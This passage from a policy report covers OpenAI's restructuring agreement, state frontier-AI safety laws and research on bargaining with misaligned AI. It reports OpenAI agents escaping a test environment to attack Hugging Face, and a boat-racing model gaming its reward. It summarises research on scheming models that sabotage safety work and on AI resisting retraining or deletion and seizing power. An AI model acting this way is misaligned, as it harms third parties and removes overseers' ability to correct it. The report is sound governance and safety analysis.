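| Independence | Most of the company's directors must be independent | The company's board decides who is independent |
| Key changes | California gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a move out of the state | California has no veto |
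| Reports | The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | OpenAI largely chooses the contents |
| Enforcement | A San Francisco court settles disputes, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing | There is no fixed penalty |

The rule on safety decisions is unusual because directors normally must give some weight to shareholders' profits. If delaying a model would cost OpenAI $2 billion and make a serious accident less likely, the directors cannot count the $2 billion as a reason against the delay. They could still argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful company take the lead, much as Anthropic argued about pausing.

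The Safety and Security Committee lets the nonprofit intervene before a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot join the company's board, but he can attend all the board's meetings and receives the information directors get. The company must give the nonprofit the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

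### What the agreement leaves open

The nonprofit controls the company through its Class N shares, which carry the power to appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit's board is free to give up these shares, but the nonprofit would then lose that power and its right to block changes to the company's mission. California would probably get 21 days' notice, since this would be a change of control, and could ask a court to intervene because the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to the mission. But if the directors had sold control for tens of billions of dollars, they could argue that the money would do more good in medical research, and a judge might hesitate to overrule them.

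The 21 days begin only once California has all the material facts, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. These terms give it a fair chance to prepare a case.

The safety committee's right of approval comes from a separate contract between the nonprofit and the company. The two parties can amend it together, much as OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their own contract, but they must promptly send any important amendment to California's attorney general. The nonprofit must also notify him before making a material change to the committee's authority.

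According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit received 26% of the shares in the restructuring. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes, and the nonprofit would then choose the replacement. This removal power is a minor weakness as long as the nonprofit's stake stays large.

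Enforcement is a bigger problem. Suppose approval was worth 20 to OpenAI and one of the conditions costs it 8. Before approval, OpenAI would accept the condition rather than risk losing the 20. Afterwards it has the 20, so it has reason to comply only if its breach cost is at least 8. A court remedy costing 10 would not be enough on its own if OpenAI saw only a 30% chance of it, because the expected cost would be 3.

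California made its approval conditional on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information, and it reserved all its legal rights, so in principle it could reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled it. But SoftBank and others, whose money gave OpenAI a reason to make concessions in 2025, have since bought shares in the new company. Reversing the restructuring would hurt these investors, who had done nothing wrong, and that now gives a court a reason to leave it in place.

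### What the nonprofit gained and lost

Not For Private Gain considered the outcome much better than OpenAI's first proposal but worse than the structure it replaced. The table draws on its comparison.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
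| Priority of the mission over profit | In all decisions | Not guaranteed | In safety and security decisions |
| Control over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |

The states thus used their leverage to recover some of the control that OpenAI had planned to remove, and the nonprofit ended up with a much larger stake than first reported. But they did not preserve the cap on profits, and its loss matters most if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable.

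Suppose the caps had limited investors to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually produced $1.2 trillion for its owners, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old terms, while a 26% stake would give it $312 billion. If OpenAI produced $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old terms but only $1.3 trillion from its stake. The old terms become better for the nonprofit once the total passes about $1.35 trillion. These figures leave out taxes and the nonprofit's earlier 2% stake, and OpenAI has not disclosed the real caps.

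The nonprofit also received a warrant that will entitle it to extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI calls this equity "significant" but has not disclosed the number of shares. To match the old terms in the $5 trillion example, the warrant would have to raise the nonprofit's stake from 26% to 80%. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant may also bias the safety committee towards speed, because the nonprofit gets nothing from it if the tenfold rise takes longer than 15 years.

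OpenAI has a reasonable defence of the financial terms. It says the stake and the warrant position the nonprofit to be the largest long-term beneficiary of its success, and the stake is already valuable. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion in assets, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It has spent little of this so far. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, less than 1% of its assets.

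### The first year of compliance

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) checked the 20 commitments and found that OpenAI had clearly met five. It presumed OpenAI was keeping eight more, because it had seen no sign of a breach. It called three others potential breaches and judged the remaining four partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Since the coalition opposed the restructuring, its favourable findings are especially credible. But outsiders can't check much of the agreement, including whether OpenAI's executives have met the attorneys general and what the safety committee's contract contains.

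The best evidence that the safety committee has real power comes from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. Kolter was under oath, but OpenAI was on trial, and showing that the nonprofit was in charge helped its case. His account also doesn't establish when the committee made the two requests. The committee already existed in 2024, so some of the delays may have come before the states' agreement.

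On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, as the second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, calls this the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move. But appointing an independent expert is useful even if done late, and OpenAI did not choose someone likely to be compliant.

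The overlap between the boards is a more serious problem. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so Kolter and Christiano can easily be outvoted. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors has little force if most of its own directors would have to dismiss themselves. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain accepts that Sam Altman is the only director who is also an employee, which would satisfy a narrow test of independence, but objects that most of the others have business ties that could affect their judgement.

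The safety committee may also lack staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The committee can ask the company's employees for help, but their careers depend on the executives whose decisions the committee is reviewing.

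Critics disagree about whether OpenAI has kept its promise to leave the mission unchanged. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that the company dropped references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. The coalition Not For Private Gain counts the promise as kept. It points out, correctly, that the agreement protects the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and adds that OpenAI has announced no change to that mission since.

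OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit business. It also says that the new structure lets the mission and commercial success advance together. They may do so in most decisions, but the states negotiated the safety rule for cases where the two conflict.

### The security incident of July 2026

The arrangement faced its hardest test in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental models escaped from an isolated testing environment. About 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In late June, OpenAI staff had already linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", according to a company report that Not For Private Gain cites.

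Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee heard about these warnings. If it did not, it could not have used its power to halt a model in response to them. The attack also happened during testing, before any release. The committee oversees both development and release, but the agreement describes its power to halt mainly in terms of releases.

OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation into the attack. The company also paused some training and testing as its next model, Astra, approached a critical level of hacking ability. Its Preparedness Framework, which governs such decisions, was 17 months old by September and included neither safeguards for models at that level nor any mention of the committee's power to halt a model. OpenAI has a narrower framework for legal compliance, and said in August that it would update the Preparedness Framework.

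Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the nonprofit and the company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

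OpenAI rejects the idea that it is unusually careless. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Pusateri has a point, since other developers' models have also broken into outside systems during tests, but this does not answer the allegation that OpenAI hid most of its incidents.

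Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply even to companies that never signed an agreement with him. He therefore did not need the leverage he had in 2025. But he has to prove his case, and the fines may be small. The law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so 80 violations by each of two defendants would cost $400,000. If a court instead counted a violation for each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion. Court orders could matter more than either sum, because a judge could require safeguards that OpenAI would otherwise be free to abandon.

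OpenAI's relations with Bonta have changed. In September 2025, while he was still reviewing the restructuring, he said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman and that the company had responded to his concerns about child safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later, he accused OpenAI in his complaint of stonewalling and of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. The agreement had entitled him to regular meetings and "timely information" about the company's operations. OpenAI may have become more cautious because it expected a lawsuit, but it also no longer needed his approval.

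### The missing report and the planned share offering

OpenAI does not appear to have published its first annual report by early December 2026, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. The agreement requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that the report is not yet late. OpenAI also has wide discretion over what to include. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes that a public benefit corporation's board decides which benefits and harms to report.

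Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain when the safety committee has used its powers, what it knew before the July attack and what resources it has received. It also wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit would keep its rights after a public share offering. OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In September it ruled out going public that year. It now expects to sell shares in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

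An offering would not automatically end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI needs the nonprofit's written approval to create most new kinds of shares that can vote for directors, and new investors would buy into a company whose charter already puts the mission first in safety decisions. Dilution would also be slow. OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would reduce a 26% stake by less than half a percentage point. The greater danger is that investors will press for a simpler structure before they buy and a board made up mostly of the company's own directors will agree.

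The offering might also give outsiders more information about the nonprofit's rights than the annual report does. OpenAI would have to describe its governance and main risks in a prospectus, as Anthropic has done, and investors could sue over misleading statements.

The attorneys general have no general right to approve the offering, but OpenAI has reason to settle with them beforehand because an unresolved lawsuit makes shares harder to sell. Other states have noticed this too. Within days of OpenAI's confidential filing, a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating the company over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI's need for capital therefore gives the states a second opportunity to bargain, though a weaker one than in 2025, when they could have held up the restructuring.

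California and Delaware could have prepared for this by letting OpenAI restructure in 2025 but requiring their consent again before a public offering, once they had seen a year of reports and a working safety committee. OpenAI would then have had a reason to staff the committee properly and publish on time. SoftBank might have paid less for shares in a company that still needed permission to go public, so OpenAI would have resisted. But with at least $20 billion at risk before the end of the year, it was in a poor position to refuse.

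## State laws that turn voluntary promises into duties

California's attorney general could bargain over OpenAI's restructuring because the company needed his approval. A statute binds every developer it covers for as long as it is in force, whether or not the developer needs the state's approval for anything. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had been writing voluntarily. Developers still choose most of what goes into these frameworks, so the laws do little to stop a company from promising less, although they do push it to keep the promises it makes.

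### What the three laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill, which would have required safety testing of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Other states followed a similar pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

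SB 53 places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the states' usual definition of such a model, which is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or that evades human control, and review it every year
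- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, including a summary of its catastrophic risks
- send the state regular assessments of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The assessments of internal models are confidential. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed them from the bill's public disclosure requirements. The public may therefore learn least about the models that a developer does not release.

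A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. According to a California legislative analysis, violations include developers' failure to comply with their own frameworks, so the law turns a voluntary promise into a duty. The fine is small for a large developer. In July 2026, Anthropic was taking in $1 million about every eight minutes. But one failure could involve several violations, and a lawsuit could cost a developer far more than the fine if it alarmed customers or investors.

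New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and imposes similar duties on large frontier developers. Its main addition is an annual independent audit starting in 2028, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0, Tech Jacks Solutions reports.

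A developer may still weaken its framework. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. New York takes the same approach. Neither law makes a framework harder to weaken than to strengthen, because the procedure is the same for both. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Illinois's audits should make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework, but a weak framework is easier to comply with.

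### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also kept its existing Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025. Not For Private Gain called the new document a watered-down version of the old one.

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

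| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | Halt work on a model with "Critical" capabilities until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy a model while its risks are unacceptable; no explicit duty to halt development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will use outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testing is available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
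| Internal use | Includes agents used only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier | Includes internal use "in some cases", for risks from models getting round oversight |
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |

The biggest difference is that only the Preparedness Framework contains OpenAI's promise to halt development if a model reaches the most dangerous level of hacking ability. Both documents describe that level in almost the same words, so one model could reach it under both. In the newer document, OpenAI says that it may approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that it might refuse approval otherwise, but a court would have trouble finding a firm duty in that wording.

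The critics have a weaker case on outside testing, because OpenAI had left itself plenty of discretion in the older document too. It had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided it said so publicly and stayed more careful than the competitor. The newer framework is broader in some ways, with a much lower threshold for severe harm and coverage of large-scale manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework's main categories.

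When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. However, Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new, narrower framework. SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks. That prohibition might apply if OpenAI falsely claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework, but not if it openly abandoned part of it.

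### Why a legal duty can lead to smaller promises

A made-up example shows why a developer might leave a promise out of its legal framework. Suppose that promising to halt development gains it 3 in trust from recruits and customers, and that there is a 10% chance it will later break the promise and lose 10 in reputation. The expected loss is 1, so it makes the promise. If the promise is in its legal framework, a breach would also bring 30 in fines, legal fees and lost business, which raises the expected loss to 4. The developer then does better to leave the promise out of the framework, and it can keep much of the trust by repeating the promise in a voluntary document.

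OpenAI had recently faced that legal risk. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that the company had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Less than four months after the claim, OpenAI published the narrower framework. The timing suggests that the claim may have influenced the decision, but OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to write a separate document, since the California and European rules define terms differently than it does.

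The voluntary promise still had some effect, since OpenAI paused some work on Astra in August. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking.

By then OpenAI had described extra safeguards for Astra, including isolated testing and stronger protection for the model's weights, so it could argue it had met its own condition for continuing. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these safeguards, although OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became so capable. OpenAI does not appear to have published an update by early December. The promise slowed OpenAI, but OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to resume.

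### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring during training and testing to catch serious incidents, such as models breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

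OpenAI may have wanted competitors to bear costs it was already paying. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could create a "moat" against smaller developers, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had itself warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs more easily than young ones. This objection is weak while the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, but it would become stronger if legislators lowered that threshold.

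The proposal could still be good even if its motive were selfish. Anthropic said competition was its main reason for dropping its promise to pause, and a law that covers every large developer reduces that pressure. If careful monitoring costs each of two rivals 5, and a rival that skips it takes 8 in sales from the other, each is better off by 13 by skipping. A penalty of more than 13 for skipping would make monitoring the better choice for both.

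OpenAI went further in September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said the company supported mandatory national rules and shared standards on when developers should slow down or stop. He also endorsed four more California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI's abilities. The legislature had already passed all four, so OpenAI's support came too late to help shape them but could still influence the governor.

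OpenAI could make its rule on halting development enforceable without new legislation by copying it into its Frontier Governance Framework. It would then risk a penalty under SB 53 if it broke the rule.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A safety law can also change how companies divide the work of making a product safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a general-purpose AI developer and specialists that adapt its system for fields such as medicine or law. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety. The developer then invests in safety and performance, and each specialist adds to what it receives. The developer and specialists share the revenue.

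In a simplified version with one specialist, the companies choose only how much safety to add. Each earns 10 for every point of safety in the finished product, and adding x points costs x². Without regulation, each company adds 5 points, so the product reaches 10 points and each company nets 100 − 25 = 75.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 8 points. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist will supply all 8 points itself, because earning 80 − 64 = 16 is better than leaving the market. The developer then earns 80, which is more than 75, without spending anything. Safety falls from 10 to 8 because the law guarantees that the specialist will do work the developer used to do.

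A rule that binds both companies can avoid this. If the law requires 6 points from the developer and 12 in the finished product, each company adds 6 and earns 120 − 36 = 84. The product is safer and both companies are better off. Neither would add the extra point alone, because it would pay the full cost and receive only half the revenue. The law works as a commitment device because each company knows the other must contribute.

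Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire whenever costs are quadratic, as in this example, and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. A rule backfires only when the safety level it requires is no higher than the market would reach without it. This can happen when the law covers specialists alone or both groups, but not when it covers only the developer.

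SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all target developers, so this model gives little reason to think they will reduce safety. The model is a better argument against laws that regulate only the hospitals and law firms that use AI. It assumes that a regulator can measure safety and strictly punish anyone who falls short, whereas the state laws mostly require developers to disclose information and keep promises they write themselves. It also includes only one general-purpose developer, so it leaves out the competition that worried Anthropic. OpenAI's narrower framework is a different side effect that the model does not cover, in which the developer avoids a penalty by promising less.

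### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could override all three laws at once, but had not done so by early December 2026. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has opposed each federal attempt to override these laws since then, argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but federal lawyers can ask a judge to strike one down.

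Two more recent proposals would combine an override with federal safety rules:

- The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require frontier developers to prepare risk plans and allow penalties of up to $1 million a day.
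- The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced with four colleagues on 23 July, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes a federal power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

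These bills would strengthen penalties but reduce states' power. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its override of state law was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. The FRONTIER Act could prevent California from adding the monitoring duties that OpenAI requested.

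The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to survive the election but thinks it could lead to a federal standard.

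OpenAI also wants a federal law, but it hopes that states will first adopt similar rules that Congress can then make national, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI's June blueprint would write the substance of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The public would gain if Congress treated the state rules as a minimum, but if Congress made them a maximum, a compromise from 2025 could for years limit what every state may require.

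### How easily each can be reversed

A statute is much harder to reverse than a company policy. Anthropic's board can approve a new policy and publish it the day it takes effect. Both houses of California's legislature would have to vote publicly to repeal SB 53, and the governor would normally have to sign the bill, so employees, campaigners and other companies would have time to object.

Having laws in three states adds protection against repeal in any one of them, but not against Congress overriding them all. Suppose each law has a 20% chance of repeal over the next five years, and these chances are independent. The chance that all three are repealed is then 0.8%. If there is also a 20% chance that Congress overrides them, the total risk of losing all three rises to about 21%. A developer that wanted to escape the laws would therefore do best to focus its lobbying on Congress.

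This protection covers the duty to have and follow a framework, but not the safeguards in it. OpenAI can narrow its Frontier Governance Framework and explain the change up to 30 days later. OpenAI says it will present important changes to the nonprofit's safety committee "for oversight", but does not say that the committee must approve them. The public will at least see the new version and the reasons for it, which Anthropic and OpenAI previously published only by choice.

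### The danger of fixing the wrong requirements

Because legislatures act slowly, bad statutes tend to stay in place just as good ones do. California took a year to pass SB 53 after Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, and AI developers released several generations of models in that time. Legislators who write detailed rules early may force companies to spend money on tests that soon become useless, while missing dangers nobody has noticed yet.

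SB 53 already shows some signs of this. Much of the law concerns models that companies are about to release, but OpenAI asked for monitoring during training and testing after an attack by models it had not yet released. The revenue threshold could also miss a developer that builds very powerful models but sells little. The computing threshold may also become outdated. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years they could match a model trained with 10^26 operations with an eighth as many, and the new model would fall outside the definition.

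California has partly prepared for these problems. Its Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, though only the legislature can adopt them. Developers write their own frameworks, so they can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law. The objection is therefore stronger against detailed technical rules than against duties to publish a plan, follow it and report accidents. Those duties should remain useful even if the main dangers change.

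But the same flexibility lets a developer remove a safeguard that still works. A legislature could require developers to give 90 days' public notice before weakening their frameworks, but not before strengthening them. A developer could still drop a mistaken requirement, but it would have to defend the change while the old rule was in force. The notice requirement would give developers another reason to promise little at the start, so the law would also have to specify some things every framework must include, such as a rule on when to stop development.

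## Agreements with AI systems that still depend on people

State laws on AI safety bind the companies that build AI models. Some researchers also want to bargain with the models themselves, in case one has goals its developer never intended. A model depends on people even more than its developer does. People own the computers it runs on and can retrain or delete it, and it has no legal right to own money, sign a contract or sue. People may lose much of this leverage if models become far more capable, so these researchers want to reach agreements before that happens.

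### Objectives with gaps in them

Developers can accidentally give a model the wrong goals because they cannot write down everything they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that an AI system's specified objective is an incomplete contract. Many systems learn from a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Developers cannot foresee every situation, and covering the ones they do foresee may cost too much. They also have no known way to score some of what they want, just as a court cannot enforce a contract term that it cannot verify.

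People can work with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Someone hired to carry boxes will walk around a vase that the contract does not mention, because they might have to pay for breaking it or lose their job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over if it is in the way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will have to learn to consult outside rules and norms as people do.

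A developer that wants to correct a model's faulty objective can face a hold-up problem, because it may discover the fault only after spending heavily on training. If the developer can retrain the model at will, it does not have to offer the model anything. But if the model could resist, the developer might have to offer it something in return for accepting the change, and the harder the model was to change, the more it could demand. One possible remedy is to leave the model uncertain about what people want, so that it values their corrections.

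### What each side could offer

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes that people make deals with misaligned models that are unlikely to take over or to build a successor that could. People would need to be able to satisfy these models' goals with fairly few resources and without doing anything they found abhorrent.

Such a model has a poor disagreement payoff. A rebellion would probably fail, and if the model does nothing, its developer will eventually replace it with another that may not share its goals. The original model could offer people three things.

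| What the model could offer | When people could check it |
|---|---|
| Evidence that it or its copies sabotaged safety work | Often at once |
| Its best effort on safety research | Sometimes only after months or years |
| A promise not to seize power | Only by watching whether it keeps the promise |

In return, people could donate to causes the model chose, give it computing time for its own projects, or promise it resources later.

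How much people must offer a model for its cooperation depends on its attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training models to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of seizing resources worth 1,000 and gets nothing if it fails. If it values every unit equally, people must offer it at least 50 to give up the attempt. If it values resources by their square root, 2.5 is enough, because the square root of 2.5 and 5% of the square root of 1,000 are both about 1.58. However, a developer that accidentally gave a model the wrong goals might also fail to give it the right attitude to risk.

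### Why a model's promise may lapse

An AI system that promises to share what it produces has a reason to keep its promise while people can switch it off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes the commitment problem that arises as AI grows stronger. In the paper's model, people can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI after the first period. If they let it continue, the two sides renegotiate their agreement to reflect the AI's greater strength. People may also not know how capable the AI has become, so they could miss their last chance to halt the transition.

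The paper also finds that people can fall below the baseline for mutual benefit even when an AI depends on them completely, if the AI does not care about them and has strong bargaining power. Fear of conflict could produce this result. If a breakdown would leave people worse off by 30, they might accept an agreement that left them worse off by 20.

### The case for legal rights

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law should let capable models make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. Their argument concerns human safety and does not require models to be conscious.

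The law currently treats a model as its owner's property. A company will want to replace a model that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, and the first model has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a game between people and AI. In each cell, the first number is people's payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
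| **People attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals. Attacking gets each side 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other does not attack, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because a model that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

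A right not to be deleted or retrained might not be enough either. People could still make the AI work only for them. The AI would obey only if obeying gave it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting back, and people would choose this over leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 to share. They can find a division that works if a one-sided attack leaves 5,000, but not if it leaves 3,999. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since whatever the right gives the AI comes from them.

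Humans and AI systems could sign a contract not to fight, but a court could not enforce it against the winner of a war. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on many small contracts, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court can enforce these because little is at stake in each one. If each side gains 3 from every trade, it will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades. Trade can then become a self-enforcing agreement, because that total is slightly more than either side could get from a successful surprise attack.

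This total ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein think would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, the total can exceed 5,000 only if that percentage is below 0.06%, however many trades there are. With daily trades, both sides would have to value next year's gains at more than about 80% of this year's, and with weekly trades, at more than about 97%. So peace requires both sides to be patient, or trades to be frequent or very valuable.

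Each side must also expect the other not to attack, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should choose peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help by signalling that people intended to trade.

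A very capable AI might still benefit from hiring people. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could do herself in half an hour. Similarly, an AI short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for more valuable work. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to take their supply.

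Salib and Goldstein would not give models rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, because models could use these rights to hide their power or increase it rapidly. They would rather grant the other rights too early than too late, though they acknowledge that those rights might be hard to withdraw.

### Promises through trusted people

Legislatures may never grant these rights, or may take too long. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, which grew out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil, uses ordinary contracts between people instead:

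1. The model names several people whom it trusts to keep their word, preferably in different countries.
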